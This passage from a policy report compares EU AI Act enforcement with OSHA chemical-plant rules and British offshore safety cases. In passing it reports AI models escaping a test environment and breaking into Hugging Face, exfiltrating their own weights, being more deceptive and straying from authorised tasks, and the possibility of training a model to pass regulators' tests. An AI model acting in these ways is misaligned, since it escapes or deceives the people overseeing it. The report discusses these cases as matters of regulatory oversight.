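| Within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations | Notification, required by the Act |
| Within five business days of the company confirming its framework | The full framework, without redactions |
| By the day of release | The model report |
| At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | An updated report |
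| 2 to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | A first incident report |

The company has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before release, so the Office should have about a week with a new framework before the model comes out. It may have no time before release with the model report. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late, when the public may already have been using the model for three weeks.

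The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

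This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, and the Code even calls for a senior manager who isn't responsible for research or products to monitor the risk work. But the company only has to send its rulebook to the AI Office, not get it approved. The model report likewise resembles the safety case that an offshore operator sends to HSE, except that it doesn't need the AI Office's acceptance.

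Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. No large Chinese developer was on the original list. Most of the relevant providers have now signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

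### What the Office can do to a company

The European Commission's mildest power is to request documents. According to its *Article 91* page, it can ask for all the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up, and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must give the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline.

If the documents aren't enough, the Office can test the model. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, even when it doesn't suspect a breach. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Act doesn't require the Office to test each new model.

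The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it, as well as any level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing, because the company could otherwise learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

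The Commission can hire outside experts for these tests. When selecting them, it considers whether they have had contracts with the company in the previous 12 months. TÜV Rheinland, by contrast, worked for the implant maker whose quality system it certified.

Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes them as measures the Commission "may request", but in practice they are orders, because a company that ignores a request can be fined. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model without such a finding, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

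A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply with a recall in an afternoon by switching the model off for European customers, but it cannot switch off copies that others have already downloaded.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, it applies to intentional or negligent breaches of the rules, including giving false information, refusing access and ignoring orders. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion for keeping the Office's testers out. Even with a one-in-twenty chance of detection, the expected fine would be €60 million at that maximum, and the chance is probably higher when the regulator has only a dozen or so companies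 to watch.

Fining a company is slow, however. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, and let the company's lawyers and technical experts see parts of the Commission's file. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Does any of this reach a model before release?

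The Act doesn't contain a pre-release review, though press accounts are loose on this point. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, an article in the technology publication The Next Web, that the Commission "can evaluate models before release", which sounds like such a review. Some of the Act's powers could apply to an unreleased model, but how far they go is uncertain.

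The main difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy and AI professionals, this and a matching exclusion in Article 2(8) mean that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On that reading, a company could refuse the Office access to a model it is still training, because legally there is not yet a general-purpose model to evaluate.

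The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Under its guidelines, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* summarises, the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run. Much in the Act's text supports this reading. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission when it knows that a model *will* cross the threshold, and Article 55 covers risks from development. Neither provision would make much sense if the duties began only at launch. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

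If the Commission is right, it can probably use Articles 91 and 92 during training, since neither limits when it may ask for information or access. Article 93 is harder to apply then, because a company can't withdraw or recall something it has never sold. Its phrase "restrict the making available on the market" might cover a planned release, though it fits a model already on sale at least as well.

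The clearest power to stop a release is in Article 5(3) of the July 2026 implementing regulation. It lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before opening formal proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs preliminary grounds for thinking the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

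Suppose an employee sends the AI Office a company's test results a week before launch. The results show that the model has reached a tier the company's own framework treats as dangerous, and that the promised safeguards don't exist yet. The Office could conclude that the company was breaching its duty to reduce systemic risk and order it to hold the release in the EU, but the company would be free to launch everywhere else.

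A company might well challenge such an order, and it is hard to say who would win. The implementing regulation is based on two articles of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and the company could argue that neither authorises a ban on a product. The Commission would presumably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly.

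Even if the power is sound, it is only for emergencies. To use it, the Office must find out about the danger in time and have grounds to suspect a breach. Article 5(3) would not cover a company that followed every rule and still built something dangerous, although the Commission might be able to act under Article 93.

Some companies may keep their best model for internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of systemic-risk models. A company that runs a system built on its own systemic-risk model in its Paris office therefore seems to be covered. It is much less clear that the Act covers a model that a Californian company uses only in California, where much of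 the most advanced work takes place.

### The first months of enforcement

In its first year of supervising these models, the AI Office could not enforce the duties it oversaw. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and treated companies that had signed the Code but not yet fully carried it out as acting in good faith. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

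The case of Anthropic's Mythos showed how little the Office could do if a company didn't want to cooperate. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of the model, which it warned could be very useful to hackers. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported that by May the Commission had met the company several times and still had no access to the model. A spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. The spokesperson also said, in Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, that the Office would have "unique access to providers' internal safety and security practices".

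The powers took effect days after news that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for using the powers had 36 people, or about two to seven for each of the 5 to 15 companies. A year earlier, the experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100 people, and for 200 people to implement the Act as a whole.

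The experts were at least as worried about whom the Office could hire. Unlike the Office, Britain's AI Security Institute has no law to enforce, yet it had attracted staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with its own headhunters, unusually high pay for government work and quick decisions. The experts praised the people the Office had already recruited, but said constant urgent deadlines left nobody free to study where the technology was going.

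On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were more substantial than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw the process from their side. Judging by the requests, the Office expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

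The Commission used the power three weeks after gaining it, which is quick by its standards. The Office has also opened a complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and a whistleblower tool of the kind the drafting experts had recommended. It appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who researches the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

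These are sensible steps, but they mostly bring the Office more information. Critics who want faster action can fairly object that a company's answers to a questionnaire are still the company's account of itself. The Commission says that dialogue remains its "first tool of choice", that it now has the structures and skills for formal enforcement, and that it will use its powers where dialogue isn't enough. A small team may get more out of cooperative companies this way than from a court case with one of them, but the approach is riskier if a company has a strong commercial reason to be slow.

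### How far to trust a developer's own assessment

With 36 people, the Office will have to rely heavily on what developers write about their own models. The best recent evidence on the quality of that work comes from METR, which evaluates advanced AI. In October 2026 it published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe in this way was low.

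METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it disagreed about why. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

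This is a serious problem for self-assessment, even though the answer was probably correct. A method that always gives a reassuring answer will be right whenever the risk is low. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, that reason for reassurance will weaken as the models improve, but the same methods might still produce the same answer. The Code tries to deal with this by requiring companies to state when their justification would stop holding, but someone has to notice when that point arrives.

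METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for the Code's rule that the AI Office gets model reports without redactions, apart from those that national security law requires. It is also an argument for having enough experts to read the reports properly. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting critical outsiders see the material. One review of one company can't establish how good other developers' reports are, and they could easily be worse.

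OpenAI provides the better case for trusting companies. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

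Holding back a flagship model costs a company money and helps its competitors, so the decision is evidence that an internal check can work. It was also the kind of decision the Code asks for. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the choice, and it could have chosen differently. Outsiders hear about the models a company stops but seldom about one that narrowly passed because somebody relaxed the standard, so it is difficult to judge the check's reliability from one cancelled launch.

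OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Under the Code, OpenAI had to send the AI Office a report on the model by the day it went on sale in the EU, but sales could begin before anyone at the Office had read the report.

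## Chemical plants and refineries in the United States: inspection without a licence

The owner of an American chemical plant doesn't need permission from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to operate it, and doesn't have to send OSHA any report before starting it up. OSHA, part of the US Labor Department, writes and enforces safety rules for most private workplaces, and can inspect plants and fine their owners. Even if a plant holds enough chlorine to poison a neighbourhood, its owner studies the hazards, decides what to do about them and keeps the paperwork for an inspector, who may not ask for it for decades.

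### The general duty and the chemical list

The general duty clause of the 1970 law that created OSHA requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA relies on this clause for urgent dangers that its specific rules don't cover, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012). To win a case, OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously hurt someone, and that the employer could feasibly have reduced it.

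A similar clause would let an AI regulator act before it had written detailed rules. The difficulty would be the word "recognized", because the worst failures of a new technology may be ones nobody in the industry has seen. Still, the developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice could hardly claim not to recognise the four risks it requires them to assess.

OSHA also has a specific rule for the most dangerous plants, called process safety management. Congress ordered it in 1990, six years after a methyl isocyanate leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. OSHA issued it in 1992. The rule applies to any site that holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. The list in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online text of the rule, has more than 130 entries. The threshold is 10,000 pounds for pure ammonia,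 1,500 for chlorine, 250 for methyl isocyanate and 100 for phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories use to make plastics. Most refineries come under the rule because it also covers sites with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid.

A plant can avoid the rule by keeping less of a chemical on site, and the rule's guidance suggests that small businesses consider this. Storing less chlorine makes a plant safer, since 1,400 pounds can poison far fewer people than 14,000 pounds. Keeping an AI model just under a computation threshold does not make it safer if better data makes it as capable as a model above the threshold.

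Lists also leave out some hazards. In April 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985, and ammonium nitrate wasn't on the list. That December OSHA asked the public for ideas on updating the rule, but by August 2026 it still hadn't added ammonium nitrate.

### The fourteen elements

The rule has fourteen parts, which safety engineers call elements:

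| Element | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| Employee participation | Consult workers about the hazard analysis and let them read it |
| Process safety information | Compile data on the chemicals, technology and equipment |
| Process hazard analysis | Work out what could go wrong and control it, with an update at least every five years |
| Operating procedures | Write instructions for every phase, including emergency shutdown, and certify each year that they are current |
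| Training | Train operators, with a refresher at least every three years |
| Contractors | Check contractors' safety records and warn them about hazards |
| Pre-startup safety review | Confirm that a new or significantly modified plant is ready before chemicals go in |
| Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and repair tanks, pipes, pumps and alarms |
| Hot work permit | Issue a permit for welding and other work that makes sparks |
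| Management of change | Assess changes before making them |
| Incident investigation | Begin investigating serious incidents and near misses within 48 hours |
| Emergency planning and response | Have an emergency plan for the whole site |
| Compliance audits | Check its own compliance at least every three years |
| Trade secrets | Give people doing safety work the information they need, even if it is confidential |

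Most of these are duties to plan, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. The only permit the rule requires is for hot work, and the plant issues it itself.

### One bleach factory

Suppose a factory in Ohio makes bleach by passing chlorine gas into caustic soda, and keeps 20,000 pounds of chlorine on site. That is about thirteen times the threshold, so the factory must do a hazard analysis.

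The factory puts together a team that includes people with expertise in engineering and operations, an employee who knows this process, and someone who knows the method of analysis. The rule lists six methods and allows equivalents. One of the six is the hazard and operability study, in which the team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if the flow were higher or lower than intended, stopped, or reversed. If the caustic soda stopped flowing, chlorine would keep arriving with nothing to absorb it and would escape through the vent. The team therefore recommends a valve that automatically shuts off the chlorine whenever the caustic soda stops.

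The factory must deal with this recommendation promptly, set a date for the work and record what it did. But the rule doesn't define how much risk may remain, and OSHA's enforcement policy lets the factory reject a recommendation if it documents a good reason, for example that another measure would protect workers equally well. Workers have a right to read the analysis, but OSHA sees it only if an inspector asks for it.

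Two years later the factory wants to make more bleach by raising the flow of chlorine by 50%. This change needs a review, although replacing a worn pump with an identical one would not. The factory must first consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, the operating instructions, how long the change will take and who has to authorise it. The person who authorises it works for the factory. A careful reviewer would notice that the automatic valve takes a few seconds to close, and that 50% more chlorine will now get through in that time. If the change is big enough to alter the safety information on file, the factory must also do a pre-startup review before it lets the chlorine back in.

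Then one night the caustic soda pump fails and the valve sticks. An operator shuts off the chlorine by hand, and nobody is hurt. The factory must investigate anyway, because the failure could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. Its team writes a report on the causes and reviews it with the workers affected, and the factory keeps the report for five years. Employers must tell OSHA about a worker's death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24, but they don't have to report a near miss like this one.

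The factory audits its own compliance at least every three years, and an employee who knows the process may do the audit. This is close to internal control under the EU AI Act, except that the provider of a CV-ranking tool doesn't have to repeat its checks on a fixed schedule.

### Inspectors, fines and the power to stop

OSHA had 629 federal inspectors on 30 September 2025, down from 812 a year earlier, according to Business Insurance's *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says*. Including staff in state-run programmes, the agency expected about 1,720 inspectors in 2026 for 144 million workers, or about 12 per million. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, puts the figure at 5 per million, which Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* describes as the lowest in at least 45 years. The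 federation is presumably counting only federal inspectors.

These inspectors cover more than 8 million workplaces. OSHA reported 30,273 federal inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 34,625 the year before. If federal staff were responsible for only half the workplaces, they would need about 130 years at that pace to visit each one once. OSHA concentrates its planned visits on dangerous industries, including chemical processing, but more than half of the 2025 inspections were responses to complaints, injuries, deaths and referrals.

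The agency also has trouble finding out where people are getting hurt. The Labor Department's inspector general found that an average of 59 percent of workplaces failed to file their required yearly injury reports between 2016 and 2020 (Occupational Health & Safety, *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness*, 2026). OSHA couldn't tell which workplaces had to file, so it couldn't effectively penalise those that failed to. This mistake is easy to make with millions of employers, but an AI regulator watching a dozen large developers should be able to avoid it.

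OSHA's fines are small. *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026) lists maximums of $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. These amounts normally rise with inflation, but they stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price index. A company that doesn't fix a problem by the deadline can owe another $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days. Employers with up to 25 workers can have their fines reduced by 70 percent.

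In Braithwaite's inequality, a company with a one-in-twenty chance of being caught in a wilful violation faces an expected fine of about $8,300. A company with $40 billion in annual turnover takes in enough revenue to cover the maximum wilful fine in a little over two minutes. OSHA can impose larger fines by citing many violations at once, but it mostly does so after a disaster, when it has had good reason to look closely.

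Federal OSHA has to ask a federal court for an order to close a plant, even if an inspector thinks people are about to die. A company that contests a citation in good faith usually doesn't have to fix the hazard until the case is over. Some American states have stronger powers than federal OSHA. California's workplace-safety agency, for example, can immediately forbid the use of dangerous equipment. The European Commission's AI Office also has stronger powers than federal OSHA on paper, since it can order a model off the market.

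### Seven years to write a rule

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that between 1981 and 2010 OSHA took from 15 months to 19 years to issue a safety standard, and more than seven years on average. Experts and officials blamed growing procedural requirements, changes in OSHA's priorities and courts' strict review of its rules.

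OSHA can in theory issue an emergency standard instead. When GAO reported, OSHA hadn't done so since 1983 because it found it too hard to assemble the evidence required by law. It issued two during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the more ambitious one, on vaccination and testing at large employers.

If an agency had started writing a standard for chatbots in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and taken as long as OSHA does on average, it would finish at the end of 2029 or later. This delay is the best argument for management-based rules like process safety management, which go out of date more slowly than specific rules. Some of the delay is a political choice, since OSHA wrote the process safety management rule quickly after Congress ordered it.

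### What the inspection studies measured

Inspections seem to prevent injuries. The best-known evidence is from California, where state inspectors chose some workplaces in high-injury industries to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited, using workers' compensation claims from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9 percent and their cost by 26 percent relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no effect on sales, jobs, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

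A Department of Labor review with the same title rated the causal evidence as moderate. The inspections were random, but the researchers didn't have the full list of firms that inspectors drew from, so they built a comparison group by matching each inspected firm to another in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some choice about which of the selected firms to visit, so the comparison group might include a few selected firms that they skipped. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes serious bias less likely.

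The same three researchers later studied a federal programme in which OSHA used a lottery to choose among workplaces with very high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3 percent over about four years, a result that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). OSHA did not visit about a fifth of the chosen workplaces in that time, and for those it did visit the estimated reduction was 4 percent. Within three years it also inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that were not chosen, so the true effect may be somewhat larger.

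This study was larger and used a proper lottery, so its smaller estimate probably deserves more weight, at least for federal inspections. A small effect can still be worthwhile. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

Publicity may improve compliance more than inspections do. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces that it fined heavily, with a cutoff of $40,000 according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to study how press releases affected other workplaces, and found that they complied substantially better and had fewer injuries afterwards. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance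 as much as a single press release did.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly feared how their own workers would react. The effect may therefore be weaker where unions and local newspapers have declined, as the American Economic Association noted in its article on the research. At AI companies it could be weaker or stronger, because few of their staff belong to unions but many could easily get a job at a competitor.

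All these studies count common injuries, such as falls, cuts and strained backs. Major explosions are much rarer, so the effect of inspection on them is much harder to measure. Suppose each of the 409 inspected workplaces in California had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major explosion every year. Over ten years, there would be about four explosions on average. If inspection prevented one in ten, the average would fall to 3.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,500 explosions in the uninspected group, or one and a half million plant-years. With only a handful of AI developers, nobody will ever have that much data on catastrophic AI failures.

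### Texas City

The difference between injuries and disasters was clear at BP's refinery in Texas City. In 2004 the refinery recorded its lowest injury rate ever, although three workers died there that year. On 23 March 2005 operators restarting a distillation tower overfilled it with flammable liquid. A gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. The liquid overflowed through an old vent stack that opened into the air, and the vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, and injured about 180.

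The process safety rule already covered much of this. It required BP to keep its alarms working, train its operators and consider where it put buildings. BP had a procedure for reviewing the trailers' location, but people moved in before the company finished the review. The rule was adequate in these respects, but BP didn't follow it.

OSHA hadn't noticed the dangers at Texas City. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but can't issue fines, found that OSHA had made hardly any comprehensive process safety inspections in the previous ten years, and none at a refinery. OSHA had chosen where to inspect largely by injury rates, and Texas City's rate made it look fairly safe.

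The rule also didn't cover organisational changes such as budget cuts. BP had ordered deep cost cuts at its refineries after acquiring the site in a merger, and the Board thought that these had contributed to the disaster. The rule's management-of-change requirement applies only to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, so a refinery has to study the risks before installing a different valve but not before cutting its maintenance budget by a quarter. The Board recommended extending the rule to organisational changes, but the current text still doesn't mention them.

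An AI developer could have the same problem. A company might carefully test every new version of its model but never assess the effects of halving its safety team or bringing a launch forward by two months.

OSHA fined BP about $21 million, then a record, for more than 300 violations. In 2010 BP agreed to pay another $50.6 million because it hadn't made all the repairs it had promised.

### Richmond and California's answer

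Sulphur compounds in the oil had been thinning a pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, for decades. Over the ten years before the pipe burst on 6 August 2012, Chevron's own specialists repeatedly recommended inspecting the pipework more thoroughly or replacing it with a more resistant steel, but managers didn't act on this advice. The burst released a cloud of vapour that surrounded 19 workers, all of whom escaped before or just as it caught fire. Smoke drifted over the nearby towns, and some 15,000 people sought medical treatment.

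Chevron had inspected the pipe, as the rule required, but it hadn't measured the thin section that failed. The rule didn't oblige it to study systematically how each part of the plant was corroding, or to choose the safer steel. A company can fulfil the duty to "identify, evaluate, and control" a hazard by promising more inspections, even when it could remove the hazard.

California's initial penalty against Chevron was just under $1 million. The company made a profit of about $26 billion that year, so the penalty equalled roughly 20 minutes of profit.

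In a 2013 draft, the Chemical Safety Board's investigators recommended that California adopt the European system of safety cases, in which an operator must convince the regulator that its installation is safe. The state instead strengthened its existing approach with a separate rule for refineries, which took effect in October 2017. Refineries must now study how their equipment can corrode, crack or wear out. They must try to remove or reduce hazards at the source before resorting to alarms and procedures. They must also assess staff cuts and reorganisations in advance, and they have much less freedom to reject their own teams' recommendations. Workers can recommend stopping a unit they think is dangerous, and qualified operators can shut it down.

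These changes address the failures at Texas City and Richmond fairly closely. But refinery operators still write the analysis and don't need approval before starting up. California has fewer than twenty refineries, so the accident figures may never show whether the new rule works.

### What carries over to AI

The rule covers a chemical plant as soon as it has enough of a dangerous substance on site, even if the plant never sells any. This is a useful precedent for AI because the EU Act may not cover every model that a company keeps for its own use. An American-style rule could apply to a developer's computers from the day it trained a model above the threshold, and could require a safety review before staff used that model inside the company.

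The idea that each site should analyse its own hazards also applies well to AI. A bleach factory and a refinery need different studies, and so do a model that writes software unsupervised and one that makes pictures. Management of change would suit AI particularly well, because developers update their models much more often than refineries replace their pipes.

But the rule relies on a body of engineering knowledge that the AI field doesn't have. It requires equipment to comply with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and its guidance lists the societies that write the codes, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. An inspector who suspects that a tank wall is too thin can look up the required thickness, but no comparable standard sets how often a model may deceive its testers. An AI inspector would spend more time arguing about good practice with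 the company, which would usually know more.

Because there are few leading AI developers, an agency of a few hundred people could station inspectors permanently at each one, as American law requires at meat plants. OSHA has to spread its inspectors over millions of workplaces. But the AI agency would depend heavily on staying on good terms with a few powerful companies, and it would have few accidents to learn from.

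OSHA's legal mandate would be too narrow for an AI regulator. It protects employees, and most of the 15,000 people who sought treatment after the Richmond fire didn't work for Chevron. The Environmental Protection Agency runs a companion programme to protect people outside the plants. It requires plants to file a plan that includes a worst-case accident. Nearly everyone at risk from AI is outside the company that builds it. A model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers, for example, may not harm the people who built it.

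Inspection after start-up also depends on being able to stop the operation when an inspector finds a problem. If an inspector finds a dangerous valve at the bleach factory in its second year, the factory can shut down and keep the chlorine in its tank while somebody fixes the valve. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can shut down every copy while the developer fixes a fault.

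## Oil platforms and chemical sites in Europe: the operator must convince the regulator

The safety-case system that investigators recommended to California after the Richmond fire comes from Britain's offshore oil industry. A British platform, unlike an American refinery, can't start up until the regulator has accepted its operator's safety case, so the operator has to resolve any doubts the regulator has before then.

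### Robens and the general duty

The British system began with a 1972 report on workplace safety by a committee chaired by Lord Robens, who had until recently run the state coal industry. The committee found "severe practical limits" to what outside agencies could do through "negative regulation" (quoted in a letter to the Queensland Parliament, 2018), and it wanted industry to regulate itself more effectively. The committee controversially blamed accidents mainly on apathy. It thought detailed rules could make the apathy worse by leading employers and workers to see safety as the government's job.

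But the Robens committee recommended a single framework of law and one national authority to replace scattered inspectorates (Hansard, 1972), so it didn't want a weak state. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974, and the new authority became HSE. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) describes the Act as a more flexible system built on the ideal of self-regulation by industry.

The Act's main duties require employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their business could endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty to others covers the neighbours of a chemical plant, whom OSHA's mandate leaves out. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

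### What "reasonably practicable" means in pounds

The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case against the National Coal Board. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"), the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if these are in "gross disproportion" to it.

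The British test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a safety measure is worthwhile if its benefit, B, exceeds its cost, C. A company must adopt the measure unless C exceeds D × B, where D is a "disproportion factor" that rises with the risk.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Using 2003 figures, HSE values a death at £1,336,800, a permanent injury at £207,200, a serious injury at £20,500 and a slight injury at £300. The harm to people from one explosion would therefore total about £37.1 million.

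The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance over its lifetime is about 1 in 4,000. Dividing £37.1 million by 4,000 gives an expected harm of about £9,300. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk completely, and it has to justify using a smaller factor.

The figure is only £93,000 for a plant that could kill 20 people because the assumed probability of an explosion is so low. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the same arithmetic would give £9.3 million. HSE knows that these estimates are uncertain and expects companies to test how much the result depends on them. It also doesn't let a company use the calculation to excuse poor engineering or to avoid established good practice.

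HSE makes most decisions without arithmetic, by comparing what a company does with recognised good practice. A company that prefers another method must show that its method works at least as well. If a new technology has no established good practice, HSE expects the company to follow whatever existing practice is relevant and then consider what more it could do. HSE's inspectors don't treat a precaution as compulsory just because a few careful companies have adopted it. If a regulator applied the same approach to AI, one developer's decision to test its models for longer wouldn't bind its competitors until the regulator had evaluated and recognised the practice.

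### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and a series of fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform run by the American company Occidental, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. He concluded that workers had started a pump without knowing that its safety valve was away for checking and that only a metal disc covered the gap, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. Gas leaked and ignited. The workers should have learned about the missing valve from the shift handover and from the permit-to-work system, the paperwork used to tell one team what another has taken apart.

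The state had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and had even prosecuted Occidental over a fatal accident in 1987 in which the same permit system had broken down. Inspectors had found individual faults but had not established why the company kept producing them. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told Parliament in November 1990 that, in Cullen's view, the existing regulatory system put too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed safety (Hansard, 1990).

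Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said there were only eight full-time professional field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. He also quoted Cullen's verdict that their inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use". Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, and that the department had raised their pay by 23 percent because industry was competing for the same people. The AI Office also has to compete with industry for staff today.

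Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them. The most important was that the operator should remain responsible for safety but have to set out, in a safety case, how it controlled major hazards and how people would escape. A new platform couldn't start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Cullen also recommended moving offshore safety regulation from the energy department to HSE, although he had found no evidence that the department put production ahead of safety.

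Some of this already existed on land. Barrell (1992) traces it to the accidents of the 1970s, including an explosion that destroyed a British chemical plant and killed 28 workers. Those accidents led to a European law on major hazards, which Britain adopted in 1984 but didn't apply offshore. In 1988 the platforms still had no equivalent. The new offshore regulations went considerably further than the onshore ones.

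### A platform's safety case, from hazard list to acceptance

The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. HSE and the government's energy department jointly enforce them for oil and gas. Oil and Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* calls the combined body the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

A company that wants to build a gas platform must send the regulator a description of the design early enough to take account of any comments the regulator makes within three months. Moving the living quarters away from the gas equipment, for example, is easy at the design stage but nearly impossible once the platform is in the sea.

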